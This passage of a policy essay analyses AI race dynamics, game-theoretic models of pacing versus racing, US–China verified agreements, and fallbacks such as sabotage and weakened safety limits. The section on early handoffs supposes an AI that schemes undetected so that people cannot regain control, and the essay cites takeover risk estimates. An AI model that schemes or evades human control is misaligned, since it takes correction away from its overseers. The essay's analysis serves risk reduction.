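In the middle range, both firms would be better off pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race regardless will race too. If safety advanced at three quarters of full speed, the two thresholds would fall to 0.25% and 0.75%. Faster safety research would therefore make pacing easier to sustain, whoever was ahead.

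In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that starts ahead deliberately lets its lead disappear. The leader slows or stops while the follower goes at full speed, and once they are level, they both pace. The leader accepts this because its rival will slow down only after catching up. But if safety is too far behind, the leader would lose too much by waiting, so it keeps racing.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm can hide its newest model for L months, it can race for that long before its rival notices and gain a lead of (1 − g)L months. With g at one half, a delay of three and a half months, as long as Mythos Preview's, would let a firm gain almost two months. In the middle range of risk, pacing breaks down if the delay is too long. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to internal models could shorten the delay.

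This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowledge increases the danger. But in their model, teams learn how capable their rivals are and then make one irreversible choice, whereas here firms see what their rivals are doing and can respond. Even this kind of knowledge can backfire. In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent, and each firm may suspect that its rival will never stop. If trust is very low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels, faster detection can at first tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop, and stopping early becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

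Other assumptions can remove the incentive to slow down. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the catastrophe affects every player's payoff in the same way, so it cancels out when a player decides whether to wait, and the players race no matter how large the disaster would be. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, by contrast, a firm can reduce the risk by slowing down. A company that believes its rivals will soon build the same dangerous system anyway is closer to the first case.

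Both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers also assume that the firms know the risk. But published estimates of the takeover risk under Plan C alone range from about 20% to 70%. Two companies looking at the same evidence could therefore place themselves in different rows of the table above, and one would race while the other was ready to pace.

### What a rule for everyone would add

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a third model, which quantifies the difference between racing and coordination. In it, three equal companies each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A one-year head start over a rival multiplies a company's odds of winning a commercial prize against that rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any company wipes out all three.

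| What the companies do | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75.0% |
| One slows to 0.06%, the others respond | 35% at the other two | Differs by company | 57% |
| A common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule, with no deadline | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

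These figures assume that every company spends 5% of its computing power on safety. If each spent 25%, the risk would be 53.6% in a race and 4.1% under a common rule with no deadline.

If China needs a year to catch up, the third row is the closest to an American slowdown that has to end before then. Its reduction is about 40% of what a rule without a deadline would achieve. In this model, most of the benefit of a common rule depends on removing the deadline, which would require China to slow down too.

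The companies race mainly because of the prize. A racing company accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces the danger 33 times as much as a rule common to all the companies would require. About nine tenths of the reduction it demands comes from the fear of losing ground. The rest comes from impatience and from each company counting only its own third of the harm.

The 75% is again an illustrative figure from the AI Futures Project. Gan assumed that racing companies use half their computing power for research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that result. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead, a common rule reduces it to 3.8%. The companies in the model also care only about their own profits, can't change their pace along the way and have no foreign rivals.

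The companies start with no lead over each other and still race, because each could get ahead. Gan finds that they would slow to the coordinated pace if every company published all its capability findings immediately, since no company could then gain a lead. A single leak would not have this effect, because the companies would keep their next discoveries secret.

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it in September, agreeing to internal controls, a team to check them, outside audits and oversight by a board committee. The accord is voluntary and doesn't limit speed, so in the model it may reduce the risk but doesn't slow the race.

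### A verified agreement

The most developed proposal that needs no lead is Plan A in *AI 2040*, in which the United States and China jointly delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, calls a joint system of regulation the plan's "linchpin". Each country would regulate its own companies and could check what the other was doing. Other countries with large AI programmes or important parts of the chip industry would join later. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal that lets each country take its time without fearing that the other will cut corners.

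Supporters of the plan think it could be verified because about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres. They expect the first verification equipment to cost less than $10 billion, and later equipment to add 0.1 to 1% to the cost of a new data centre. A secret project using smuggled chips would be too small to keep up.

The plan also includes safeguards in case it collapses, so that neither country could use the years of agreement to build up computing power for a sudden race. Each country could hold a switch that disables the other's new data centres. The countries might also build these data centres abroad, where a rival could destroy them without starting a world war. American ones could go in Mongolia, for example, and Chinese ones in Canada.

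Plan A steers progress towards more computing power and away from better algorithms, since inspectors can count chips more easily than ideas. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that researchers might discover a way to run superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another pointed out that if both governments knew such a method, each could use it in secret. A member of the team replied that *AI 2040* includes a stricter option, Plan S, and said it might even be better.

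*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes to halt dangerous advances instead of slowing them. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computation used in a training run and restrict dangerous research. It would track AI chips to check compliance, and people could keep using today's AI.

### Sabotage, weaker safety limits and early handoffs

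The other fallbacks don't need a rival's consent, so a leader in a hurry may find them easier to choose.

In Plan B, the United States sabotages Chinese projects, which can prolong an existing lead but can't replace a lost one. If sabotage slowed China by 25 to 40%, as in *AI 2027*, a six-month lead would last eight to ten months during a complete American pause. If the lead were already gone, American companies would have to work at full speed for a year to get three to five months ahead, even with the same sabotage.

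In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that cyberattacks would be enough. They also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. But a government might take that risk if it could see an intelligence explosion under way in the rival country. In the games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe, the losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI.

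A milder threat is to start racing again. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, this threat can sustain pacing when the risk is in the middle range. Each firm paces as long as the other does, and races forever if the other stops. The threat works only if a firm can detect a violation and is still able to race. A cap on research computing like Parrack's would preserve that ability.

A company can also keep up by relaxing its own safety limits. This gives it an advantage if its rivals don't do the same, but the experiment suggests that they might. In Gan's model, if all three companies cut their safety share from 25% to 5%, the risk in a race rises from 54% to 75%, and none of them gets ahead.

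A company could also hand research decisions to AI before it has finished checking whether the AI is trustworthy. Plan C ends with a handoff anyway, and without a lead there is pressure to do it sooner. An early handoff would save a lot of time, because checking results is slow. But people need that time to find out whether the AI is scheming, and if it is, they may be unable to take back control. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain takes this risk with Safer-4.

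Armed forces could face a similar temptation. Rendall and colleagues warn that weaker states that are falling further behind might automate decisions about nuclear weapons, and cite the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system as a precedent. An AI making these decisions could miss things that people understand intuitively, and an enemy might be able to manipulate it.

| Fallback | Does it work once the lead has gone? | What has to go right | What happens if it fails |
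|---|---|---|---|
| Verified agreement | Yes | Both governments consent and can detect cheating | The race resumes |
| Sabotage | Only after the country has built a new lead | The rival slows down and doesn't escalate | Retaliation or war |
| Weaker safety limits | It may keep the company level | Rivals keep their own limits | Everyone is less safe and nobody gains |
| Early handoff | It may keep the company level | The AI is already trustworthy | People may lose control permanently |

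Of the four options, only an agreement would make both countries' AI safer. It would also do the least harm if it failed, provided that neither side had secretly pulled far ahead. Eli Lifland also estimates that it would be better than sabotage or a race. But it would take the longest to arrange, and a company or government that waits until its lead has gone may not have time.

### Whether parity makes an agreement easier

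When neither side expects to win, both have more reason to accept a deal. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the Americans turn down a treaty because they are ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the follower slows down only once it has caught up. China may also be more open to a deal than many Americans assume, since Rendall and colleagues think it does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

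Those who want a lead first, including Aschenbrenner and Anthropic, expect China to make concessions only if it is behind. Parity also makes cheating more tempting, because two months of secret progress would put a country that is level ahead but would matter little to one that is a year behind. Because AI is much harder to count than missiles, Rendall and colleagues fear that both sides could enter a war believing they would win.

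The terms of a deal are a problem whether or not the lead disappears. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A attracts China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. A deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment. If China caught up before the talks began, the United States would have less to concede, which would remove part of Friedman's objection but still leave open who inspects military sites and how to divide the benefits.

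Even if the best American and Chinese models were equally good tomorrow, the United States would still have six to nine times as much computing power as China. American officials could reasonably expect to pull ahead again, and Chinese officials could fear that they would. By the logic of Gan's model, both would have reason to keep racing.

An agreement to protect the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments might also help. The facilitators of the tabletop games came to think that a good outcome often required one, though trust was difficult and deception common even when teams agreed to slow down. If losing the race no longer meant domination, both sides would have less reason to cut corners, just as lower enmity makes the winner safer in *Racing to the Precipice*. The findings from the games are the impressions of three people who ran them, so they are weak evidence about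 real governments.

Parity probably makes a leader more willing to negotiate but makes an agreement harder to trust. Parity would help most if the two countries could already inspect each other's data centres and unreleased models when they reached it.

### US–China talks in December 2026

The two governments are a long way from that. So far they have the incident hotline set up in September and the dialogue on testing and incidents that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described in November. Neither country has committed to slowing down, and the dialogue Bessent described does not include inspections or limits on computing power.

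The account linked to China's state broadcaster wanted proof that American companies follow the same safety rules, and the voluntary White House accord would be weak proof. President Trump's refusal to slow down and the chip controls Congress is considering would also complicate a deal.

The hotline could still help if an AI system causes an accident that one side might mistake for an attack. But accident reports would not show either government what the other's companies are developing in secret, and neither could rely on a slowdown without that information.
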